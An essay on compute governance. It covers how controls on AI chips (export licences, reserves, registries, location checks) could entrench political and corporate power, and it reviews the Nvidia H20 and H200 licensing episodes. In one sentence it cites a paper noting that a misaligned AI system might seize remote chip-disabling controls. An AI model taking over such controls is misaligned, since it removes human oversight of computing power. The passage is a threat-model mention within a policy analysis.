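# How controls on AI computing power could be used to entrench power, and how to limit that risk

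## Why control over AI chips is also power over people who use them

Compute governance means steering how people develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) by controlling the hardware it runs on. "Compute" means computing power, which engineers count in chips or in arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP). Governments already practise compute governance when they restrict exports of advanced chips or pay for academics to use them. Researchers have proposed much stronger measures, including a register of every advanced chip, switches inside the chips and official permission for the largest projects. The usual aim is to stop people from developing dangerous AI. But someone who can stop a dangerous project can generally stop a harmless one too, and may be able to monitor it, favour it or charge it for permission to continue.

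### Chips, data centres and rented computing

An AI chip is a processor that does enormous numbers of simple calculations at once. Many are graphics processors, which companies first designed to draw images on screens. Researchers began using them for AI in earnest around 2010 to 2012. Developers make a modern AI system by training it. During training, the chips run a large mathematical model over vast amounts of data, and an algorithm keeps adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its output. Running the finished model to answer a question is called inference.

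One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but the answers add up. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that most AI compute goes to inference, the running of trained models. Amazon's cloud business put inference at 90 per cent of its own workload. Control over chips therefore gives power over everybody who runs a service on an existing model, as well as the few firms that build new ones.

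Training a frontier AI model requires tens of thousands of chips wired together in a data centre, an industrial building that can cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars. One Amazon cluster that Sastry and colleagues describe had 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each box of eight draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needed more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Few organisations can afford this. Meta, Google and Amazon own their chips, but most developers rent from a cloud provider. Outside China, three providers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) dominated the market when Sastry and colleagues published their paper.

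A customer who rents AI chips has no physical access to them. She sends instructions over a network, and the provider passes them to the chips and bills her by the chip-hour. The provider therefore has to know how many chips she uses and for how long, and can cut her off by closing the connection. These powers come from how renting a computer works, and nobody designed them as a tool of government.

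### Why chips and not data or code

Data and algorithms are hard to govern because people can copy them. Once a research paper is online, taking down the original changes very little. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips are physical, and only one person can use a given share of a chip's capacity at a time.

Sastry and colleagues break this contrast down into four properties. Compute is detectable, because a large cluster draws as much power as tens of thousands of American households and its builders need permits, cooling and a grid connection. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can unplug it or refuse to connect a user. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up how fast each one works. Its supply chain is also extremely concentrated. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the world's most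 advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML of the Netherlands can build. They rate AI's other inputs and the trained model on the same properties.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

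These are the authors' judgements, not measurements. The paper also adds the qualification that finding a data centre does not reveal what its customers do there. Most large data centres host ordinary computing as well as AI, and an outsider needs the owner's help to tell the two apart.

Later writers have criticized the argument on two grounds. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) accepts that compute is a practical bottleneck for frontier research but denies that it is a good proxy for the risk that someone will turn a model into a weapon. It argues that the approach persists because export-control offices are used to regulating objects they can inspect and license, such as chips. The second criticism is that the four properties may not last. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an engineering survey of 20 proposed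 controls, adds that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and that China is investing heavily to end its dependence on foreign chipmaking.

Those are serious objections to the claim that compute controls would catch a determined and dangerous developer, but they do much less to show that controls would lack power over everyone else. A developer that wants to hide can split its work among several providers or buy smuggled chips, while a university that rents openly in its own name stays within the controller's reach. A control could therefore get steadily worse at its safety purpose and still work well for putting pressure on people who obey the law.

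### Three powers and how each goes wrong

Compute gives a regulator three capacities in the scheme of Sastry and colleagues: visibility, allocation and enforcement. Each has a characteristic abuse.

Visibility means knowing who is building or running large AI systems, and how. A regulator could require cloud providers to report their biggest customers, or could learn a good deal from patterns of computing activity without opening anyone's files. For example, a cluster that serves the public constantly exchanges internet traffic, whereas a training cluster mostly reads data stored nearby. According to Ansari, software classifiers have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model, although nobody was trying to disguise the work on the systems tested.

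A government could abuse reporting rules on AI computing power to surveil the people who use it, and how many people it could reach depends on the reporting threshold. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump's administration revoked in January 2025, set its main threshold at 10^26 operations. Sastry and colleagues put the price of renting that much compute at about $100 million, so only large companies would have appeared in the records. But a fixed threshold will cover more of the industry as projects grow, and officials could also lower it.

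Allocation means deciding who gets compute. In its mild form, a government pays for academics' access, though credits that researchers spend with existing cloud companies strengthen the largest of those companies. The strong form is a compute reserve, in which one or more governments would buy most or all of the leading chips at market price, then resell or lease them at whatever pace they thought safe. Sastry and colleagues sketch a version in which the reserve's operator might review the evidence every six months and decide to fill only half of each order, keeping the remaining chips for at least another six months. The operator could also refuse large orders from buyers it had not vetted.

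An operator with those powers could fill its friends' orders and halve its critics' orders. It could also demand money, shares or political loyalty in return for approving an order. It would have this leverage because chips are scarce. The same paper describes companies with multibillion-dollar budgets waiting months or years for large deliveries, and anyone who can shorten that wait can ask for something in return. The paper warns that a reserve might give too much power to its member states or to the individual officials who run it, which seems right and perhaps understated.

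Enforcement means preventing or punishing a breach of the rules, usually through fines and prosecutions. Hardware would allow more direct methods, such as a chip that slows down or stops when its official permission expires. Sastry and colleagues consider it an advantage that a regulator could apply such methods selectively. Governments cannot see what a buyer does with a chip, so current export controls target countries and companies, and they restrict harmless research as well as harmful uses. A control that acts on a single workload would restrict less harmless work.

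Control over AI chips would also let whoever holds it cut off one laboratory, or one company that had displeased a minister, and leave its rivals running. This selective denial is probably the hardest problem in the field, because the precision that makes a control less wasteful also makes it useful for persecution. A ban on chip sales to a whole country is crude, but everybody can see it, and all the people it hurts have a shared reason to object, but a single customer whose permission was not renewed may struggle even to prove that anyone made a decision.

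*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper about limits on access to AI models, identifies nearly the same abuses. It warns that officials or firms could use hardware controls to spy on legitimate research, suppress commercial competitors or deny compute for political reasons.

### Stolen controls and rightful controllers

Sastry and colleagues call compute governance a "double-edged sword" because it can serve widely shared aims such as safety, but can also help rulers restrict civil liberties and hold on to power. The harms they list are lost privacy, leaks of commercial and strategic secrets, economic damage to an industry that has grown without needing permission, and the centralisation of power. They separately list reasons why controls might fail, including that some capable models need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations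 to train, roughly a hundredth of what GPT-4 needed. A rule strict enough to cover a dangerous model of that size would also cover many harmless ones.

The paper separates the technical dangers of centralisation from the political ones. The technical danger is that an outsider takes over the controls. If a regulator can disable chips remotely, so can a hacker who breaks into the system, and the paper adds that a misaligned AI system might too. A regulator that collects reports on every frontier project also creates a store of secrets worth stealing, and staff who leave to join a competitor could take some of those secrets with them.

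The political danger is that those who rightfully control AI chips will misuse that control. Companies may capture the regulator, bending its decisions to their advantage, for instance by supporting rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Officials may use control over chips against their opponents. The authors point to past cases in which centralised power entrenched inequality, suppressed dissent and led to bad economic decisions.

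Good engineering can do a lot about the technical danger but very little about the political one, because the abuser in the political case already has access to the controls. Strong encryption therefore doesn't answer a concern about tyranny. Better security may even make things worse, since a switch that outsiders can't disable also can't be disabled by the people it is used against.

The paper says much more about mechanisms than about politics. Its chapter on risks gives the political ones a single paragraph, and the more specific warnings appear beside the measures they concern. For instance, it asks how corrupt or oppressive policymakers could misuse a register of chips, and warns that putting AI under one international organisation could make it easier for an oppressive government to monopolise the technology. A footnote says that, as of February 2024, compute providers did not seem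 to use their position for political or ideological ends, though they might in future. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, notes that several of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI and calls the resulting suspicion of bias healthy. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024), a shorter public version, is blunter about the dangers, saying that officials could find more opportunities for corrupt or power-seeking behaviour and that "some things are better ungoverned". The full paper does propose safeguards, including an exemption for small-scale computing and review by the courts.

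### Who the controller is

How bad an abuse can get depends on who holds the control (the controller) and what the people under it can do in return.

A state that controls computing power within its borders has power over people who live under its laws. It can order a cloud provider to report a customer or close an account, and punish the provider for refusing. In a reasonably free country, people can respond by going to court, lobbying the legislature or talking to a newspaper, but they have none of these options where the government controls the courts and newspapers.

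A state can also use its control over compute to pressure other states. Because the supply chain runs through so few places, a handful of governments can decide which countries get advanced chips. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, describes how a government can also claim jurisdiction over a data centre on foreign soil through the cloud company that operates it. According to the paper, whether the government can actually extract data or restrict use depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing treaties. The people affected have no vote in the controlling state and usually little standing in its courts. Some proposals would add remote off-switches, which Ansari expects many states to find unacceptable. He points out that even the International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for such schemes,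 works with its members' consent and cannot shut down their reactors remotely.

Control over chips also gives firms power over their customers. Cloud providers routinely suspend accounts, and a chipmaker with built-in licensing could enforce its terms of service on machines it had already sold. Customers have their contracts and the option of switching to another seller. That option protects them less in a market with three large sellers, and less still when the seller is also a competitor, as Google is to any AI start-up that rents from it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the broader point that the organisations that control compute also set the agenda for what gets built and evaluated.

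In practice, these controllers work through one another. Sastry and colleagues worry that cloud companies would grant too much access for profit, and suggest that regulators set the conditions for access and the companies apply them. That is sensible, but it also means that a government can cut off access through systems it does not own, and that a customer who loses access may not know whether to sue the company or the state.

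### Three questions for any control

An assessment of a chip control has to describe what the controller can learn or do, rather than the control's stated purpose. For example, if a chip stops working when its permission expires, whoever issues permissions can stop the chip by refusing to renew its permission, whatever the law's reason for requiring one.

Controls on AI chips differ in whether the controller can target a single user. A compute reserve would let an official choose which buyers to exclude. A cap on the number of AI chips that factories may produce each year would raise prices for everybody and price some buyers out, but it would not let an official choose which ones.

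A judge, a legislature, a rival supplier or a second person whose consent is required might be able to stop whoever controls the computing power. Their speed matters as much as their legal authority. A provider can close an account in seconds, but a court may take months to order it reopened. By then, a small company that rents all its computing may have gone out of business.

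## Control over chip sales, and what it has been used for

Most of the proposed controls on AI chips are new or have not been implemented, so nobody has had much chance to abuse them. The exception is export licensing, which the US government has required for sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022. Since April 2025, officials have blocked one chip, released it, asked for a share of the revenue, and then made a similar deal for a much better chip. Nvidia's lawyers and the Chinese government have both resisted, sometimes successfully.

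### How a US licence works

An export licence is official permission to ship a particular product to a particular buyer abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, decides which products need one. For AI chips, it uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip does each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 8,000. If a chip's TPP is above the limit for its destination, the seller has to apply for a licence.

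The review policy matters as much as the limit. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse an application unless there is an unusual reason to grant it, while under case-by-case review they weigh each application on its merits. In January 2026, BIS moved exports of chips with a TPP below 21,000 to China and Macau from presumed denial to case-by-case review, according to *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a briefing by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

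A Reuters report in The Korea Herald, *Nvidia's AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions set by Trump*, describes what happens to an application that officials are inclined to approve. The Commerce Department circulates it, with proposed conditions, to the departments of State, Defense and Energy. Once those departments agree, Commerce may send the conditions to the seller, in effect asking whether it can accept them. The seller may suggest changes, which then go back to the other departments.

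This procedure gives officials a lot of choice. They can approve one buyer and refuse another, limit the quantity, or delay a decision. They can also bring a new chip under control with little warning. The Wire China reports that Biden administration officials privately informed Nvidia in 2022 that two of its flagship chips, the A100 and H100, now needed licences. A few weeks later Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, publicly explained the aim. He said it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead of China in technologies such as semiconductors.

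### The H20: blocked, released and charged for

Nvidia responded to the limits by designing a weaker chip for China, the H20. On 9 April 2025, OPB's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's H20 chip crackdown* (2025) reported that the government had dropped a plan to restrict it. BIS was short of staff at the time and had lost its most senior export-control expert. But that same month the government required licences for the H20 and for the MI308, a comparable chip from Nvidia's rival AMD, apparently with no intention of granting any. Nvidia said in a regulatory filing that the government had cited the risk of H20s ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. *Market opens for Nvidia and AMD GPUs following a White House meeting* reports that China had provided 13 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in 2024 and 24 per cent of AMD's. Nvidia announced write-offs of $5.5 billion, according to The Next Platform's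 *The Art Of The GPU Deal*.

Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, spent months lobbying against the block. According to Mint's *With billions at risk, Nvidia CEO buys his way out*, he argued to President Trump that restrictions would push Chinese companies to become self-reliant, so it was better to keep them dependent on American technology. He also offered to invest up to $500 billion in the United States. In July the administration agreed to let sales resume.

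The official purpose had more or less reversed. In April US officials wanted to keep the chip out of China, and by July they wanted Chinese companies to buy it. In return for the release, Chinese officials allowed a $35 billion deal involving US chip-software makers, which they had held up for about a year, and froze an inquiry into an earlier Nvidia deal. Particle's *Trump Administration to Clear Nvidia H20 Chip Exports to China*, which is weak evidence because it is an aggregator's summary, adds that US officials had linked the H20 to talks about rare-earth magnets.

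Three weeks after the announcement, Nvidia still had no licences. Huang met Trump again in August, and within two days the Commerce Department began to issue them, according to a Financial Times report relayed by The Sun (Malaysia), *US grants Nvidia export licenses for China chips after Trump meeting*. That week Trump had also asked for 20 per cent of Nvidia's H20 sales to China, and Huang negotiated him down to 15. AMD struck a similar deal. OPB's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip* (2025) reported that Trump said he had told Huang, "I want you to pay us as a country something." Trump also called the H20 obsolete, which would mean that the security case for blocking it in April had been weak. But if the chip was still useful to the Chinese army, a payment to the US Treasury did nothing to change that.

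Mint reports that White House technology staff had not vetted the demand before Trump made it. Nvidia would not discuss the terms, and said in a statement carried by Fortune (2025) that it follows the rules the US government sets. But no rule yet covered the arrangement. In late August Nvidia's finance chief was still waiting for a regulation to codify it, although some Chinese customers already had their licences, The Irish Times' *Nvidia growth outlook hit by China uncertainty* (2025) reported. She thought the company might ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s that quarter, which would have given the government $300 million to $750 million.

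### The H200 terms

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China in exchange for a 25 per cent surcharge, as Albergotti reported in *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* (2025). The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that the H200 was almost six times as powerful as the H20.

Officials did have security arguments for allowing H200 sales to China. Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) cites a person familiar with the discussions as saying that Trump saw less risk in the sale because China's Huawei already offered systems of comparable performance. According to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Plans to Approve Export of Nvidia's H200 Chip to China*, some officials thought the H200 would let Nvidia compete with Huawei without putting China ahead. Others, including Secretary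 of State Marco Rubio, had already defeated Nvidia's attempt to sell a cut-down version of its newer Blackwell chip. So the controls kept their original purpose for the best chips, while officials bargained over the second-best. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* finds that the two approaches ran in parallel because of a lack of coordination. BIS was also drafting measures to contain China, including one that would make it harder for TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix to run their Chinese factories.

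The Bureau of Industry and Security published the new policy in January 2026, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Its main terms appear in The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*. Nvidia must ensure an adequate supply in the United States, a third party must review the chips before export, and Chinese buyers may not use them for military purposes. Sales to China may not exceed 50 per cent of sales to American customers. The applicant must also certify that its customer screens its own users and prevents unauthorised remote access, and must list remote users with ties to Iran, Cuba, Venezuela and other countries of concern. The bureau quoted its head, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, as saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

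The government collects its 25 per cent as an import duty. The third-party tests must take place in the United States, although most of the chips are made in Taiwan, and a chip sent from abroad straight to China still faces a presumption of denial, as Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out. In practice, sellers therefore have to bring the chips into the United States first, and the White House imposed a 25 per cent duty on imports of such chips in the same month. The proclamation cites national security, while Axios' *Trump imposes 25% tariff on some semiconductors, including Nvidia chips* (2026) describes the duty as part of a broader deal to draw revenue from sales in China. A month earlier, Asianet Newsable's *Elizabeth Warren Demands Nvidia CEO Testify* had explained that officials would treat their share as an import tariff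 because US law bars taxes on exports.

The tests may well be useful, but a laboratory in Taiwan could presumably have run them, and The Korea Herald reports that many people saw the requirement as a way to collect the fee. An outsider cannot tell from the published rule how much of it is for security and how much is for money, and a judge might find it nearly as hard to tell.

Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, gave a harsher account in December 2026, after the committee questioned Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, behind closed doors. The New Republic's *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale* reports Meeks's claims that Trump personally negotiated the government's cut with Huang, that Teter warned Nvidia it could not lawfully just hand over profits, and that the administration then devised the tariff as a workaround.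 Meeks also said that Trump had first demanded 50 per cent of the profits, and that Nvidia gave $25 million towards a new White House ballroom about a month before the deal. Tom's Hardware's *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees* notes that he offered no evidence that the gift was a condition of the licences. This is one party's version of the testimony, though the tariff itself is on the public record.

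All of this concerned China. The Commerce Department also drafted a rule that would have required permits for AI chip exports worldwide, which could have given officials the same bargaining power over buyers everywhere. It withdrew the draft in March 2026.

### Pressure from the seller

A company that needs a licence can also pressure the officials who grant it. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) relays a November 2026 Semafor account of how Nvidia bargained over the H200 conditions. On a January call with more than a dozen officials working on the terms, Nvidia's Teter said he was in a meeting with Trump and Huang and told them, "He wants this to go fast." The draft conditions would have required sellers to know who their cloud customers were before shipping, and to vet anyone who bought more than a few thousand chips. Teter called the cloud requirement a deal-killer. Nvidia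 wanted the vetting threshold raised to tens of thousands of chips, which would have exempted orders worth billions of dollars. In another exchange, Teter scolded officials for failing to carry out the president's agenda.

The Commerce Department replied that agencies routinely work with individual companies on licence conditions, which often change in response to legitimate business concerns, and that four departments sign off on the final version. This defence is partly fair, since the ordinary procedure does invite applicants to suggest changes, and officials who never listened to sellers would write conditions that nobody could meet. But the procedure depends on officials feeling free to say no, and Teter was reminding them who could overrule them.

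Nvidia was also passing on its customers' views. In February it had said it was only an intermediary and could not accept conditions on its own. According to a December committee summary of Teter's testimony, reported in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026), the Commerce Department shared its proposed conditions with Nvidia, which sought comments from Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu. The Chinese companies supplied edits, and Teter presented their position to US agencies on a call that Kessler had asked him to join. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies. It is not clear whether Commerce adopted any of the edits. The department again cited longstanding practice and said the conditions it settled on protected national security.

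Nvidia had quickly expanded its lobbying. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that the company had four lobbyists in 2022 and 34 in 2025, while its lobbying spending rose from $90,000 to nearly $5 million a year. That is very little compared with the sales at stake. Meeks also claims that officials wrote the H200 rules for Nvidia and then presented them as rules for the whole industry. If so, smaller chipmakers had to accept terms that their largest competitor had negotiated.

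Nvidia's access extended to enforcement. In the summer of 2025 Teter emailed the Commerce agents investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of smuggling Nvidia chips to China, and told them that Kessler had approved the contact. They replied that it would be "highly unusual" to give him information about an open case. The Justice Department took over soon after, and some officials there worried that Kessler's dealings with Nvidia had tainted the investigation. Commerce says that Kessler never ordered anyone to share information with Nvidia, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Officials had considered blacklisting Megaspeed as early as spring 2025, but it was still not on the list in November 2026, although a former Commerce official told Semafor that the department can act extremely fast when it wants to.

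### Nvidia's unwritten rule

Nvidia may also have imposed its own control. The Financial Times reported in November 2026, citing five unnamed people, that the company had told cloud providers to limit their Chinese business. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*, a provider must earn at least 51 per cent of its revenue from customers outside China. Sales staff and regional managers reportedly began passing this on by word of mouth in the summer. The requirement applies worldwide, but only to future contracts.

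Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Standard's *Nvidia orders data centre clients to reduce China exposure, FT reports*. Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure* says that Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it, but issued a statement that US policy encourages every cloud provider to win business everywhere it can. That statement is hard to reconcile with the reported instruction. The Chinese-language World Journal reports that another outlet, The Information, described the condition as guidance that Nvidia had not yet made mandatory.

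If the reports are right, Nvidia, a private company, has made a worldwide rule about who may rent AI computing power. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026) notes that Nvidia has published no written version, and second-hand accounts disagree about what the rule requires. TechRadar refers to customers "outside China", while The Standard refers to "non-Chinese companies". A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore might fit the first description but not the second. A cloud provider could ask its Nvidia sales representative which is correct, but it would have no document to cite in a dispute and no obvious body to appeal to. Its existing contract would offer little protection, because the threat is that Nvidia will not sign the next one.

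That threat is serious because Nvidia chooses its buyers. TechRadar reports that in 2026 the company cut the number of Asian companies authorised to buy its AI chips by more than half. A rack of its B300 chips, which US rules bar from sale to China, cost about $600,000 on the international market and about $2.8 million in China in October. The gap gave providers a strong reason to serve Chinese customers, and Nvidia a strong reason to worry about smuggling while US officials were watching it closely. Nvidia might have acted to satisfy the US government, whose November 2026 rule on remote access deals with the same rental route. The motive makes little difference to the Singapore provider who told the Financial Times that strict enforcement would "definitely hurt business".

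### China's refusals

A dependent country can weaken its supplier's power over it by refusing to buy. When the US government allowed sales of the H20 chip to China, the Chinese government told its companies not to use it, citing security concerns. Some analysts thought China was holding out for a better chip, and within months the US offered the H200. Late in 2025 the Chinese government also banned foreign AI chips from data centres that receive state funding, to support domestic chipmakers.

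The H200 met the same resistance. Chinese officials gave ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and the AI developer DeepSeek preliminary approval to import it, but later steered companies away from ordering. In February 2026 a senior Commerce official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By mid-May the US government had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Reuters' *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported that none had arrived. Trump said that China "chose not to" approve the purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval*. The US government was due a quarter of the revenue from H200 sales to China, so it had earned nothing from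 them so far.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) dates China's national semiconductor policy to 2014, eight years before the chip controls, so not all of this is a reaction to American pressure. Refusing American chips also puts Chinese companies at a disadvantage while Chinese chips lag behind Nvidia's, and the refusal has not held completely. US officials approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, and a Chinese university with close ties to the army reportedly bought H200s in October despite being on a US blacklist. Still, the United States loses leverage as Chinese customers stop needing its chips. Nvidia once had about 95 per cent of China's market for advanced chips, and Huang says its share of AI accelerators there has fallen to practically zero.

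The refusals also gave Chinese officials a way to control their country's companies. A Chinese developer that wants H200s needs approval from two governments, and China's has been approving importers by name.

### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman set out a general theory of this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argue that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs that most traffic must pass through. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch the traffic, which they call the panopticon effect, after a prison design that lets one guard see every cell. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. One of their main cases is SWIFT, the messaging service banks use for international payments. US officials used its data to trace terrorist funds after 2001, and Western governments later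 had Iranian banks disconnected from it.

Chips fit the chokepoint effect well. Nvidia designs most of the chips that buyers want and TSMC makes them, so US officials could stop H20 sales within weeks. Farrell and Newman also expected targeted states to try to leave such networks, as China is doing. But their theory is mainly about states coercing other states, and in the chip cases much of the pressure was between the US government and an American company. Trump extracted a payment from Nvidia. Nvidia, which had a kind of influence in Washington that SWIFT's managers never had, used its access to Trump against the officials regulating it, and perhaps imposed a worldwide rule on its own customers.

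No official in these cases withheld chips from a domestic opponent. An export licence would be a poor tool for that, since it applies to goods that leave the country and not to an American university or newspaper that rents its computing at home. Fears that a president would use compute controls against critics therefore have to rest on other evidence. The licensing record supports a narrower worry, because officials used their power to refuse licences to demand payment for them, while still citing national security. The January tariff comes closest to a domestic control, because it exempts chips for use in US data centres and somebody has to decide which importers qualify.

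The panopticon effect is much weaker for chips than for payments. A bank sends a message through SWIFT for every transaction, but a chip passes through the licensing system only once. Officials learn the buyer's name, but after delivery they depend on inspections and what the seller tells them. According to Meeks's statement in Asianet Newsable's *Meeks Claims Trump Negotiated Nvidia Chip Sales to China Scandal*, Teter knew of no check by Nvidia on any H200 after it reached China. Freedom Bunker cites a Bloomberg report that Nvidia sold Megaspeed about 50,000 more chips than it disclosed to the US government.

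## Chip registries and location checks

A chip registry, meaning a record of who owns each advanced AI chip and where it is, would let export officials track chips after delivery. Location verification would let them check that a chip is where its owner says it is. Congress is close to requiring some kind of check on exported chips, and Nvidia has started to impose its own. Registries and location checks would both make smuggling harder, but they would also give whoever runs them a detailed picture of who has computing power.

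### A chip's life in a registry

A registry operator first needs a reliable way to tell one chip from another, and printed serial numbers are too easy to fake. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes a US case in which alleged smugglers set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and attach labels. A better identifier is a secret number that the manufacturer builds into the chip, paired with a public number. To test a chip, an inspector sends it a random number. The chip signs that number using its secret number, and the inspector checks the signature against the public number. A dummy can't produce the right signature, and replaying an old signature doesn't work because the random number changes each time.

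The chip's designer or the factory makes the first entry at manufacture, recording the chip's public number, model and first buyer. It helps if both report, so that the factory's count can be used to check the designer's. If a registry had required every chip to have an owner, somebody would have had to explain the 50,000 undisclosed chips that Nvidia reportedly sold to Megaspeed.

When an owner sells a chip, the seller and the buyer should both confirm the transfer before the registry's operator changes the name on the record. Otherwise a seller could invent a buyer. A shell company can still confirm a purchase, so the registry is reliable only if someone also checks who controls each owner.

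Inspectors then compare the record with what is in the building. They don't need to test every chip. If 5 per cent of the chips recorded at a site are missing, a random sample of 60 will include at least one missing chip about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). But the visit has to be a surprise. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that owners who know the date can move things before the auditors arrive. Inspectors also have to look for unregistered chips. Ansari notes that infrared imaging can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat. Power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation, though, and no published study gives their rate of false alarms.

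The last step is retirement, when a chip fails and its owner throws it away. If an owner only has to report a chip dead to remove it from the record, he can sell a working chip to a smuggler and claim it failed. The operator therefore needs evidence, such as the broken chip or a certificate from a recycler it trusts.

### Finding a chip by signal delay

Inspections are slow and expensive, so several proposals rely on timing. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number and measures how long the signed reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is close. If *t* is the round-trip time and *v* is the speed of the signal, then the distance *d* between server and chip obeys

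*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

The division by two accounts for the signal travelling out and back. Light travels about 200,000 kilometres a second in optical fibre. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds (0.01 seconds), the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres in total, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server.

This distance is a maximum, and the chip may be much nearer, because cables rarely run straight and computers take time to respond. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the estimate. Each server's measurement places the chip somewhere within a circle around that server, so measurements from several servers narrow the location to the area where the circles overlap. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University,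 puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. That distance corresponds to roughly a third of a millisecond in the formula above.

An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it look nearer. If a smuggler moves a chip from Singapore to Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, its reply to a server in Singapore will take at least 45 milliseconds by fibre. Leaving a computer in Singapore to pass messages along doesn't help, because the signature still has to come from the chip. To fake a quicker reply, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret number and put it in a machine near the server, which is difficult if the chip's designers have protected the number well. A radio link would also help a little, because radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 kilometres a second, faster than signals through fibre. A cautious inspector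 would therefore use that speed and conclude from a 10-millisecond reply only that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. The simplest trick is to keep the chip off the internet. The server then gets no reply, which could mean that the chip is in China or under repair.

A delay measurement can't identify a chip's exact site, because a circle 20 miles in radius may contain dozens of data centres. It may not even show which country the chip is in. Singapore and the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, for example, are separated only by a narrow strait. The measurement also can't show who is using the chip. TradingCenter's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* gives the hypothetical case of a server that stays in the same room while its operator rents it to a different customer. The result of the location check doesn't change. The measurement doesn't show the workload either,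 since a chip can sign a random number whether it is training a model or forecasting the weather.

These gaps limit the technique as an export control, because a Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia without moving them. They also limit its use for surveillance, because an official with only the delay measurements would know roughly where some chips were and nothing about the people using them. The danger to users comes mostly from other information the official might combine with the measurements.

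### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require such checks. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. Supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's version of the defence bill already contained the act.

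On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the act in the final package, Eastland reported for Bloomberg. Eastland cited unnamed people as saying that negotiators had made minimal changes. Congress had not yet released or passed the package, so the act was not law and its final wording was not public.

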